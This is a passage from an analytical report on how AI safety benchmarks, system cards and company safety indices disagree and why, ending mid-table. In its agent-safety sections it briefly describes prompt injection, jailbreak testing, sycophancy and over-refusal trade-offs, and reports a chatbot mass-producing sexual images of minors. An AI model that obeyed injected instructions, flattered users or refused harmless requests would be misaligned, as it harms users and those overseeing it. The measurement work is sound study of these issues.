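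BBQ's multiple-choice format also affects the score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised measured safety by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The open-ended answers needed a different scorer, so the increases reflect the whole change in procedure and don't show that the models became safer.

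Software built around a model can change the format without the tester noticing. In one set-up, a program split each question into parts, sent them to several copies of the model and combined the replies. The copies usually did not see the answer options. On the sycophancy questions, this set-up lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A ranking of models tested without such software could therefore be wrong for products built on them.

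Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined score from four benchmarks would separate the study's six models. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval of 0 to 0.879. Khan and Hadfield-Menell say Gringras found almost no common signal across benchmarks. The interval in the October 2026 version is too wide to support that conclusion, since a combined score could be useless at one end and very good at the other.

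### Safety tests for agents

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by sending emails or running code. This creates further safety risks, and the benchmarks for them test quite different things. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell from records of agents' actions that their behaviour was unsafe. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that its user requests. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, an attack known as prompt injection.

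Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked in *Safety, or Just Capability?* whether a developer could use one of these tests in place of another. Across their first seven models, the correlation between safety on AgentHarm and the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared on R-Judge was −0.64. This looked like a trade-off, with models that resisted harmful tasks also raising more false alarms. Once they had results for 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

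The first result was not strong evidence, because two unrelated rankings of seven models would show a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. Even the result for all 18 models was unstable. The correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out, so the study does not show that the two tests are unrelated in general.

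Many comparisons of benchmarks use panels this small because testing leading models is expensive. A conflict between two tests on a handful of models shows that the choice of test affected the results for those models, but rarely that the tests conflict in general. A correlation from such a panel deserves as much doubt when it suggests that the tests agree as when it suggests that they conflict.

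A larger comparison can still give unclear results. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to reach a target. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four random rankings would average 0.25.

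| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Noise within AgentDojo is unlikely to explain this disagreement, because the models ranked very similarly across four of its simulated workplaces (Kendall's tau of 0.76 to 0.92). Li, Fung and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks probably measure independent kinds of safety.

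Two details weaken that conclusion. InjecAgent hardly ranked the models, since ten of the 11 behind the W figure scored zero. The AgentDojo results are also odd, because three leading models failed every time on one prompt injection test and never on the other. The study calculated the AgentDojo failure rate as one minus the benchmark's security score. If that score counted successful attacks, the ranking would be reversed, and Grok would be the least safe model on AgentDojo too. Nothing in the study suggests this mistake, but agreement between the workplaces would not reveal it. Someone should rerun the test before anyone relies on the result.

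### A score that requires no judgement

Wang and colleagues found a plainer fault in R-Judge. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of records labelled unsafe that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some degree. The program's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

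AgentHarm has a different weakness, because it counts an agent as safe if it tries to do harm and fails. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models. On R-Judge, it correctly judged 4% of harmless behaviour to be safe, the lowest rate of any model. Some of its apparent safety on AgentHarm may come from failing at harmful tasks rather than refusing them, but the published score does not separate the two.

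### Poor tests or several kinds of safety

As with the bias tests, safety benchmarks may disagree because the tests are poor or because safety has several parts that don't rise and fall together. There is plenty of evidence that some tests are poor. A scorer that calls 97% of answers unsafe and a metric that rewards a fixed answer are faulty on almost any definition of safety. Weaknesses are also common in language-model benchmarks more generally. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 of them, most not about safety. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Definitions of the tested property were given in 78%, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

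The same review found that 61% of the benchmarks treated the property they measured as a combination of parts, which fits the second explanation. Desai and colleagues make a similar point with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It combines five signs, including pulse, that are each useful to measure even though they need not correlate with one another. Desai and colleagues therefore don't treat weak correlations among safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are badly constructed.

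If safety has several parts, tests of the same part should agree. Wang and colleagues found such agreement between AgentHarm and a separate test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), which both measure compliance with harmful requests. After the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, the correlation between the two was +0.72 across 19 models. The interval was wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, but the two tests agreed much more with each other than either did with R-Judge.

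*CAREBench* (2026) compares five models on two child safety benchmarks, its own and the older Safe-Child-LLM, and finds that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rank in opposite orders on the two. GPT-5.4 was good at refusing direct harmful requests, which Safe-Child-LLM emphasises, but it often missed the earlier warning signs that CAREBench covers. A parent and a content moderator could reasonably care about different benchmarks. Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had high failure rates on both. Five models are too few to show how the two benchmarks relate in general.

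Poor scoring explains many of the extreme results, but not all of the disagreement. Benchmark developers can fix much of the scoring problem by testing their scorers on current models and reporting unclear answers separately. Better scoring would not remove the conflict between refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. For subjects such as privacy, the evidence can't yet show how much of the disagreement comes from poor scoring and how much from this conflict, because testers have not agreed on which answers count as harmful. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no multi-aspect safety protocol that testers had applied consistently to the leading models.

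For now, a claim that one model is safer than another is most believable when it is about a specific harm, such as fraud, and holds under more than one scorer. A privacy claim based on a single benchmark deserves much less weight, even if the benchmark used thousands of prompts.

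## What developers publish about their tests

Even good tests don't help a buyer choose between two chatbots if one developer reports results only for fraud and the other only for privacy. The buyer could run the missing tests, but Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people choosing a model commonly rely on the developer's published results instead. Those results usually appear in a system card (also called a model card or model report), which developers publish when they release a model.

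### Shared tests for capability but not for safety

Stanford HAI checked which results developers had reported for seven well-known models. It looked at nine general capability benchmarks, such as GPQA for science questions and SWE-bench Verified for programming, and nine responsible AI benchmarks, such as BBQ for bias, StrongREJECT for security and SimpleQA for factual accuracy.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, out of 9 | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported, out of 9 |
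|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only 5 of the 63 possible responsible-AI results. Any two of the top three models share at least seven capability benchmarks. GPT-5.2's only responsible-AI result was on StrongREJECT, which no other developer reported. Of the 21 possible pairs of models, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large could share a responsible-AI benchmark.

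A developer may have run a test even if it published no result. Stanford HAI points out that developers do evaluate their models internally but rarely publish the results on a common set of benchmarks. The counts also depend on which nine benchmarks Stanford HAI chose. A developer that published results from ten other safety tests would still score zero.

Some of the inconsistency is justified. The right fairness metric depends on the use, so a general-purpose model has no obvious fairness test to report. This reason applies less to jailbreak resistance, which matters for almost any chatbot, yet developers also vary widely in whether and how they report it. Independent evaluators such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI don't make up for the missing results, because they mostly test reasoning, coding and mathematics.

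### Comparisons with a company's own models

Developers sometimes support their safety claims by comparing a new model with one of their older ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from red-teaming, and is better at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 shows a low level of misaligned behaviour, including deception and helping users with misuse, similar to that of Opus 4.8.

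Existing customers can use these claims to decide whether to upgrade. The claims don't help anyone choose between Astra and Mythos 5, because OpenAI measured responses to its own collection of requests and Anthropic used its own automated assessment.

Readers also need to know exactly what a result applies to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so the two could get different results on the same test of dangerous requests.

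Developers may also revise a system card after release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later, the company clarified which alignment tests it had constructed after training and added that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Someone who read only the first version might have given the results more weight.

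### One virology test in three reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported results on at least one shared test of a dangerous capability, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. A high score is a warning sign, because the same skill could help someone make a biological weapon. The change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 shows that the company was still using the test in June 2026.

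In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared how the three companies reported the test in spring 2025.

| | OpenAI's o3 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the one correct answer | Choose every correct answer | Choose the one correct answer |
| Labelled confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |
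| Scores of human experts | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version of the test, which suggested no progress in virology. When SecureBio tested them on the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version could probably no longer distinguish the two models. A reader who saw only the name of the test would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published it only after the o3 report.

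Human scores also change how a result can be interpreted. In its report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores for the report's six chemical and biological tests. They found that the model did better than the experts on three, and that the difference was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The VCT comparison favors the model because the human scores came from the harder version of the test.

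### What STREAM would make comparable

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting this kind of test, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard is a checklist, with a three-page template for developers to fill in. A complete report would explain which threat the test relates to, how many questions it has and how the developer graded the answers. It would also give the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the uncertainty in the score and a human or other baseline. The checklist also covers elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing effort that testers used to get the best performance out of the model.

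Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the three reports and found that 16 of the 23 criteria were met, fully or in part, by at least one report. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full description of elicitation, or a concrete account of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. For instance, readers could not tell whether Anthropic's private set of 33 questions about biological weapons tested simple recall or the ability to plan.

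The reports met fewer criteria for each individual test than the combined figure of 16 suggests. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest counts for any test were 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's. Developers could therefore improve their reports a lot just by copying one another.

These grades involve some judgement, and all three graders had helped write STREAM. They let the companies object before finalising the results. The reports came out before STREAM existed, so the low counts show that information was missing but don't mean that developers had broken a promise.

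If all three companies followed STREAM, a reader would see at once that they had used different versions of VCT. The reader still might not be able to rank the models, because STREAM covers only how developers describe their tests. Two developers could meet every criterion using entirely different benchmarks.

### Social impacts that developers rarely report

Biological weapons are among the risks that developers document best. Reuel and colleagues looked at seven other topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They collected 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, such as research papers and leaderboards. Independent evaluators produced 211 of the later sources.

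The researchers scored the level of detail on each topic from 0 to 3. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. For environmental and financial costs, they used modified criteria that counted details such as hardware and resource use. The table gives the averages for four large developers.

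| Topic | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Labelling and moderation work | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

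These scores measure how much detail a company publishes, so one that published a thorough account of a very biased model could still get a 3 for bias.

Developers as a whole reported least on labelling and moderation work, which only 8% of release reports covered. Reuel and colleagues describe reporting on environmental costs and privacy as near zero too, although Meta's average score of 2.75 for environmental costs shows that a large company can report them in detail. The average environmental score for all developers fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025.

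Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting on bias declined, though less steadily. The average for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third. Each of these quarters includes at most 22 models, so a few releases can change the average considerably.

Independent evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. Some of this gap probably comes from the method, because the researchers searched for independent papers on each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, but gave a developer's report a zero for every topic it left out. The gap is still large, and it matters most where outsiders can't do the evaluation themselves. An independent tester can measure bias by putting questions to a model, but only the developer knows what it paid its data labellers or how much computing power it used.

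### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked disclosure since 2023. It has 100 indicators, and a company earns a point for each one on which it discloses enough information. One indicator is whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results at release. Another is whether it published code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat those evaluations. Others cover training data, energy use, usage policies and protection for whistleblowers.

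*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third and latest edition of the index. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, with help from an AI agent that searched for information they might have missed.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Changes to the index explain part of the 2025 fall. The 2025 edition revised the indicators for the first time, made several of them harder to meet, and added four companies that scored poorly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

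The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports to the researchers also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Many companies used their 2024 reports to publish new information.

Even so, some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. The revised indicators alone probably don't explain drops that large, especially since IBM and Writer improved under the same indicators.

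Developers readily share capability results, but no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Readers therefore can't tell how much of a high score reflects memorization.

On the index, Anthropic met every indicator that OpenAI met except those on bug bounties and data retention, and it met others that OpenAI did not. Anthropic therefore ranks as more transparent under almost any weighting of the indicators. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history, but it is not evidence that IBM's models are safer than anyone else's. The scores also become outdated quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 among the models assessed, and their developers have each released several newer models since.

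### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two proposals with similar names would put evaluation results into a common format. EvalCards is a short form for developers to complete, and Evaluation Cards is a website that gathers existing results automatically.

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting before designing the reporting form they present in *EvalCards*. The form has fields for the languages tested, each capability and safety benchmark with its metric and prompting method, and any outside risk assessment. Comparing two completed forms would show which tests the two models shared and whether the developers ran them the same way.

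The researchers tried to fill in the form for three models using public documents. They found no safety benchmark results for Qwen3-4B-Base or Gemini Flash 2.0, though Google's announcement of the Gemini model mentioned an internal safety review. The developers of OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct reported only a safety average of 80.6 across six datasets. A model could reach that average despite doing badly on one dataset, so a buyer worried about toxicity would learn little from it. Three models are too few to estimate how common such gaps are, and Dhar and colleagues have not yet tested whether the form helps readers.

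*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) works on a much larger scale, combining about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Its website traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced-mathematics part of a benchmark called MATH-500, in results from Artificial Analysis. The site also attaches four signals to help readers interpret the results.

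| Signal | What a reader can learn | Gap in existing results |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the basic settings needed to rerun the test are available | 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one |
| Completeness | How much documentation the benchmark has | The median benchmark has 10.7% of the desired information |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score | Only one party reported a score for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark |
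| Comparability | Whether set-ups differ and whether scores disagree | Scores differ by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric |

The comparability result is the most worrying for a buyer, because it suggests that a model's score often depends on who reports it. But the threshold doesn't adjust for chance variation, so some of these disagreements may be noise. The 181 cases are also a tiny and probably unusual part of the collection.

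The completeness figure may understate how well benchmarks are documented. It means the median benchmark has about 3 of 28 fields filled in. But much of the information was supposed to come from automatically generated descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. For the rest, the information may exist in a paper that the system hadn't processed.

Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to reproduce it, compared with 17% for outsiders' entries. This comparison calls for similar caution, because some developers may have published their settings in documents that the website did not capture.

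Results on safety benchmarks came mostly from outsiders. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of these results, compared with 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found a similar division of labour for social impacts, although many of the same researchers worked on both projects.

### Why developers withhold details

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is, but they suggest why better forms alone may not be enough.

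Cost was one reason. An interviewee from a non-profit mentioned a lack of research staff, and one from a company said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". STREAM's template and the automatic collection behind Evaluation Cards would make reporting cheaper. Dhar and colleagues advise against requiring tests that would strain a developer's computing budget. None of this would fund the tests a developer has skipped, and running one is likely to cost far more than filling in a form.

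Security is a better reason for keeping some details private. A full account of a biological weapons test might help an attacker, and published questions can end up in training data and spoil the test. Reed and colleagues suggest that elicitation methods may also be commercially valuable. STREAM proposes that the developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues also recommend publishing one example question with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI has done. A statement from an independent body could reassure readers that a test was sound, but it would help them compare two models only if the same body, or bodies using the same criteria, had examined both.

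Several interviewees said that good tests did not exist. One said there were no evaluations for bias because it depends so much on context, and another said that designing new evaluations took an enormous amount of time. Energy use is also hard to assess because some computing providers won't reveal where their data centres are. Reporting formats cannot solve these problems, though researchers can at least see from an empty field where they need to develop a test. The lack of good tests can't fully explain the drop in environmental reporting, because developers used to publish much more.

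Concern about reputation probably explains part of that drop. One interviewee said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad, and another said that the political climate had led them to play down bias. Reuel and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure, along with legal protection for developers who report in good faith. Evaluation Cards instead shows readers what is missing, without grading anyone.

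Public scrutiny may do more to improve the worst reports than the best ones. Five of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranked in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

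## Combining separate properties into one grade

Even if every developer published comparable results, a buyer might find that one system was safer and another fairer. An overall grade combines these results into a single number or letter. Whoever assigns the grade has to choose the properties, score each system on them, decide how much each property counts, and combine the scores by some rule. Changing the properties, the weights, or the rule can reverse a ranking even when nobody disputes the scores.

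### Two systems and three rules

Suppose system A scores 90 for safety, 60 for fairness and 60 for privacy, while system B scores 70, 75 and 75.

| Rule | A | B | Value judgement in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 70 | 73.3 | A point of fairness or privacy is worth as much as a point of safety |
| Average with 0.6 on safety and 0.2 on each of the others | 78 | 72 | A point of safety is worth three points of fairness or privacy |
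| Lowest of the three scores | 60 | 70 | Strength in one property cannot make up for weakness in another |

B ranks higher under the first and last rules, and A ranks higher when safety counts for more. To find where the order changes, let w be the weight on safety and split the remaining weight equally between fairness and privacy. A's grade is then 60 + 30w and B's is 75 − 5w. The two are equal when 35w = 15, so w is 3/7, or about 0.43. A buyer who gives safety more weight than that should prefer A.

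More testing could not show which weight is right. A company choosing a chatbot for teenagers might reasonably put a weight of 0.6 on safety, while an employer screening job applicants might put most of the weight on fairness. The lowest-score rule avoids weights, but under it A's safety score could fall from 90 to 61 without changing its grade. The rule also equates a 60 for fairness with a 60 for safety, although the two scores come from different tests.

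The effect of equal weights depends on how the assessor divides up the properties. If the assessor split safety into misuse and accidents, and each system got its old safety score on both, each of the four properties would have a weight of one quarter. Safety would then count for half the grade, and A would win by 75 to 72.5. Guidelines group their principles in different ways, so two assessors using different guidelines could both weight every principle equally and still recommend different systems.

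Weights make no difference when one system is at least as good as the other on every property.

### When improving one property worsens another

Weights matter in practice because a system that does well on one property may do badly on another, as several experiments summarised by Stanford HAI suggest. In one, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four collections of face pictures and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. To improve privacy, they used a method called differential privacy, which adds noise during training to keep anyone from picking out an individual's data. It improved privacy on all four collections but reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy, with accuracy falling by up to 33 percentage points in some set-ups. No method they tried improved all four properties.

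Improving one property can also harm some groups more than others. Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging patient records. In their Alzheimer's test, stronger privacy protection lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. Encryption-based methods kept fairness steadier but needed two to three times as much computing power, so some conflicts between properties result from limited budgets.

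These experiments used narrow systems, so their numbers can't be applied to a general-purpose chatbot. The conflicts also depend on the method. When Kemmerzell and Schreiner used more varied training images to improve robustness, explainability and accuracy also improved, while privacy and fairness fell only slightly. But where properties conflict, averaging their scores encourages developers to accept a loss in one for a larger gain in another. With equal weights, a change that adds 15 points for privacy and removes 10 for fairness raises the overall grade.

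### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent attempt to grade AI companies overall. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The index's summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
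|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
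| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Staff at the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, policies, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. The experts used the US grade scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, and judged companies against absolute standards rather than against each other. A company's score in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

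The six domains count equally, so existential safety, with four indicators, affects the grade as much as information sharing, with ten. Indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, and each expert decides which matter most.

The top four companies would stay in the same order under almost any weighting of the domains, because each company's letter grades are at least as good as those of the company below it in every domain. The order further down is less stable. xAI's grades match or beat Z.ai's in every domain except current harms, so a reader who ignored that domain would probably rank xAI at least level with Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud's grades match or beat Z.ai's in all six domains, yet Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 higher, which can happen because the institute averages the unrounded scores behind the letters.

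Rounding can also turn a small change in score into a change of grade. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and got a C+. Its new score of 2.28 is below the boundary of 2.3, so it dropped a grade after losing 0.03 points. With seven graders and two new indicators, a change that small is no evidence that OpenAI became less safe.

#### Companies, not systems

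The index grades companies, and only four of its 37 indicators are model benchmark scores. Most of the others cover topics such as whistleblowing policies, outside testing and plans for controlling future AI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* calls it more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products. Fairness has no indicator of its own, so someone choosing between systems A and B would learn little about it from the index. User privacy is one of nine indicators in its domain.

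An average can also hide the fact that matters most to a particular buyer. Krishan (2026) points out in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the experts also criticised Anthropic, the company at the top of the index, for "questionable military engagements". These include a reported link to a strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but that such use would not break the company's rules because a human made the final decision. A buyer who considers military targeting unacceptable would want to see that indicator separately from the average.

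#### Criticisms and replies

The index's most serious weakness is that it relies mainly on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety work. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. They are four of the five lowest-ranked companies, and answering the survey is one of the index's indicators.

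Giving companies no credit for safety work that outsiders can't see is fair if the grade measures whether a company has earned trust, but less fair if readers take an F to mean that its models are dangerous. Missing information also isn't the only reason for low grades. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 when it skipped the survey for the first time since 2024, but the experts also criticised it over reports that its Grok chatbot had mass-produced sexual images of minors.

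Another criticism is that the experts graded inconsistently. They explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral also pursue defence partnerships. The institute says that leaving the weights to the experts lets them emphasise what they consider most critical, but admits that this makes grading less consistent. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the experts agreed.

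The institute that publishes the index also campaigns for limits on AI development. Its 2023 open letter called for a pause in training large AI models and, TIME reported, attracted 30,000 signatories. One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reject that policy and still test its models carefully. The institute leaves all grading to outside experts, which limits its influence on the results, but it chose both the experts and the indicators.

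The companies have mostly defended their work rather than disputing the method. After the previous edition, OpenAI said it shared its safety frameworks and evaluations and tested its models "rigorously", according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). xAI sent what appeared to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". A Google spokesperson told The Independent that the company's framework set out specific protocols for severe risks. The same article quotes a critic who wanted proof that the annual risk of losing control of AI was as low as one in 100 million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. A letter grade doesn't correspond to a specific level of risk, so it can't show how far a company is from such a target.

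### AILuminate's grades for systems

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades AI systems. Version 1.0 covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, *AILuminate*, 2025). *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (AIwire, 2024) quotes Mattson arguing for simple grades as "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with".

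MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that most of the grades are relative. Testers count how many of a system's answers violate the benchmark's rules and compare that count with a reference built from two of the safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, a small size by current standards.

| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many as the reference |
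| Fair | More than 1.5 and up to 3 times as many |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers |

Every grade except Excellent, which is an absolute standard, depends on the reference's violation rate. Suppose the reference gives violating answers 2% of the time. Systems with rates of 2.8% and 1.2% would both be Good, although the first has more than twice as many violations as the second, and a system at 0.9% would be Very Good. If MLCommons switched to a safer reference with a rate of 1%, the 2.8% system would drop to Fair and the 0.9% system to Good, even though neither system had changed.

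The boundaries between grades are also a choice. In the trial version, a system was in the worst category if its risk was at least four times the reference level, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024). A system at 3.5 times the reference level would have been in the second-worst category then but would be Poor now. MLCommons requires anyone who advertises an overall grade to state the language, the benchmark version, the system tested and the date they looked up the result. This rule is sensible because the grade means little without those details.

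Version 1.0 began with English and tests single questions and answers. MLCommons left out hazards that it says need longer conversations to detect, including bias, so a Very Good grade is not evidence that a system is fair. The overall grade is based on the share of violating answers, so violations count about the same whatever the hazard, even if a buyer would consider some far worse than others.

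The grades also depend on how people use the system. MLCommons runs a separate test with prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI reports that most models in a trial of that test were rated Good or Very Good under ordinary use, but nearly all scored worse under attack, some by a full grade or more. The trial identified models only by number, so buyers can't tell which held up best. Combining the two results into one grade would require another weight, because attacks matter more for a chatbot open to the public than for one that only a company's accountants can use.

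### What happened with sustainability ratings

Investors have had a similar problem for decades. Rating agencies grade companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, which covers matters as different as carbon emissions, working conditions and corruption. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings, which measure the much better-defined risk that a borrower will default, have a correlation of 0.99.

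To find out why the agencies disagreed, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category and estimated the weights that best reproduced its overall ratings. This let them trace the disagreement to three sources. The AI examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the study.

| Source of disagreement | Share | What the same disagreement could look like in AI |
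|---|---|---|
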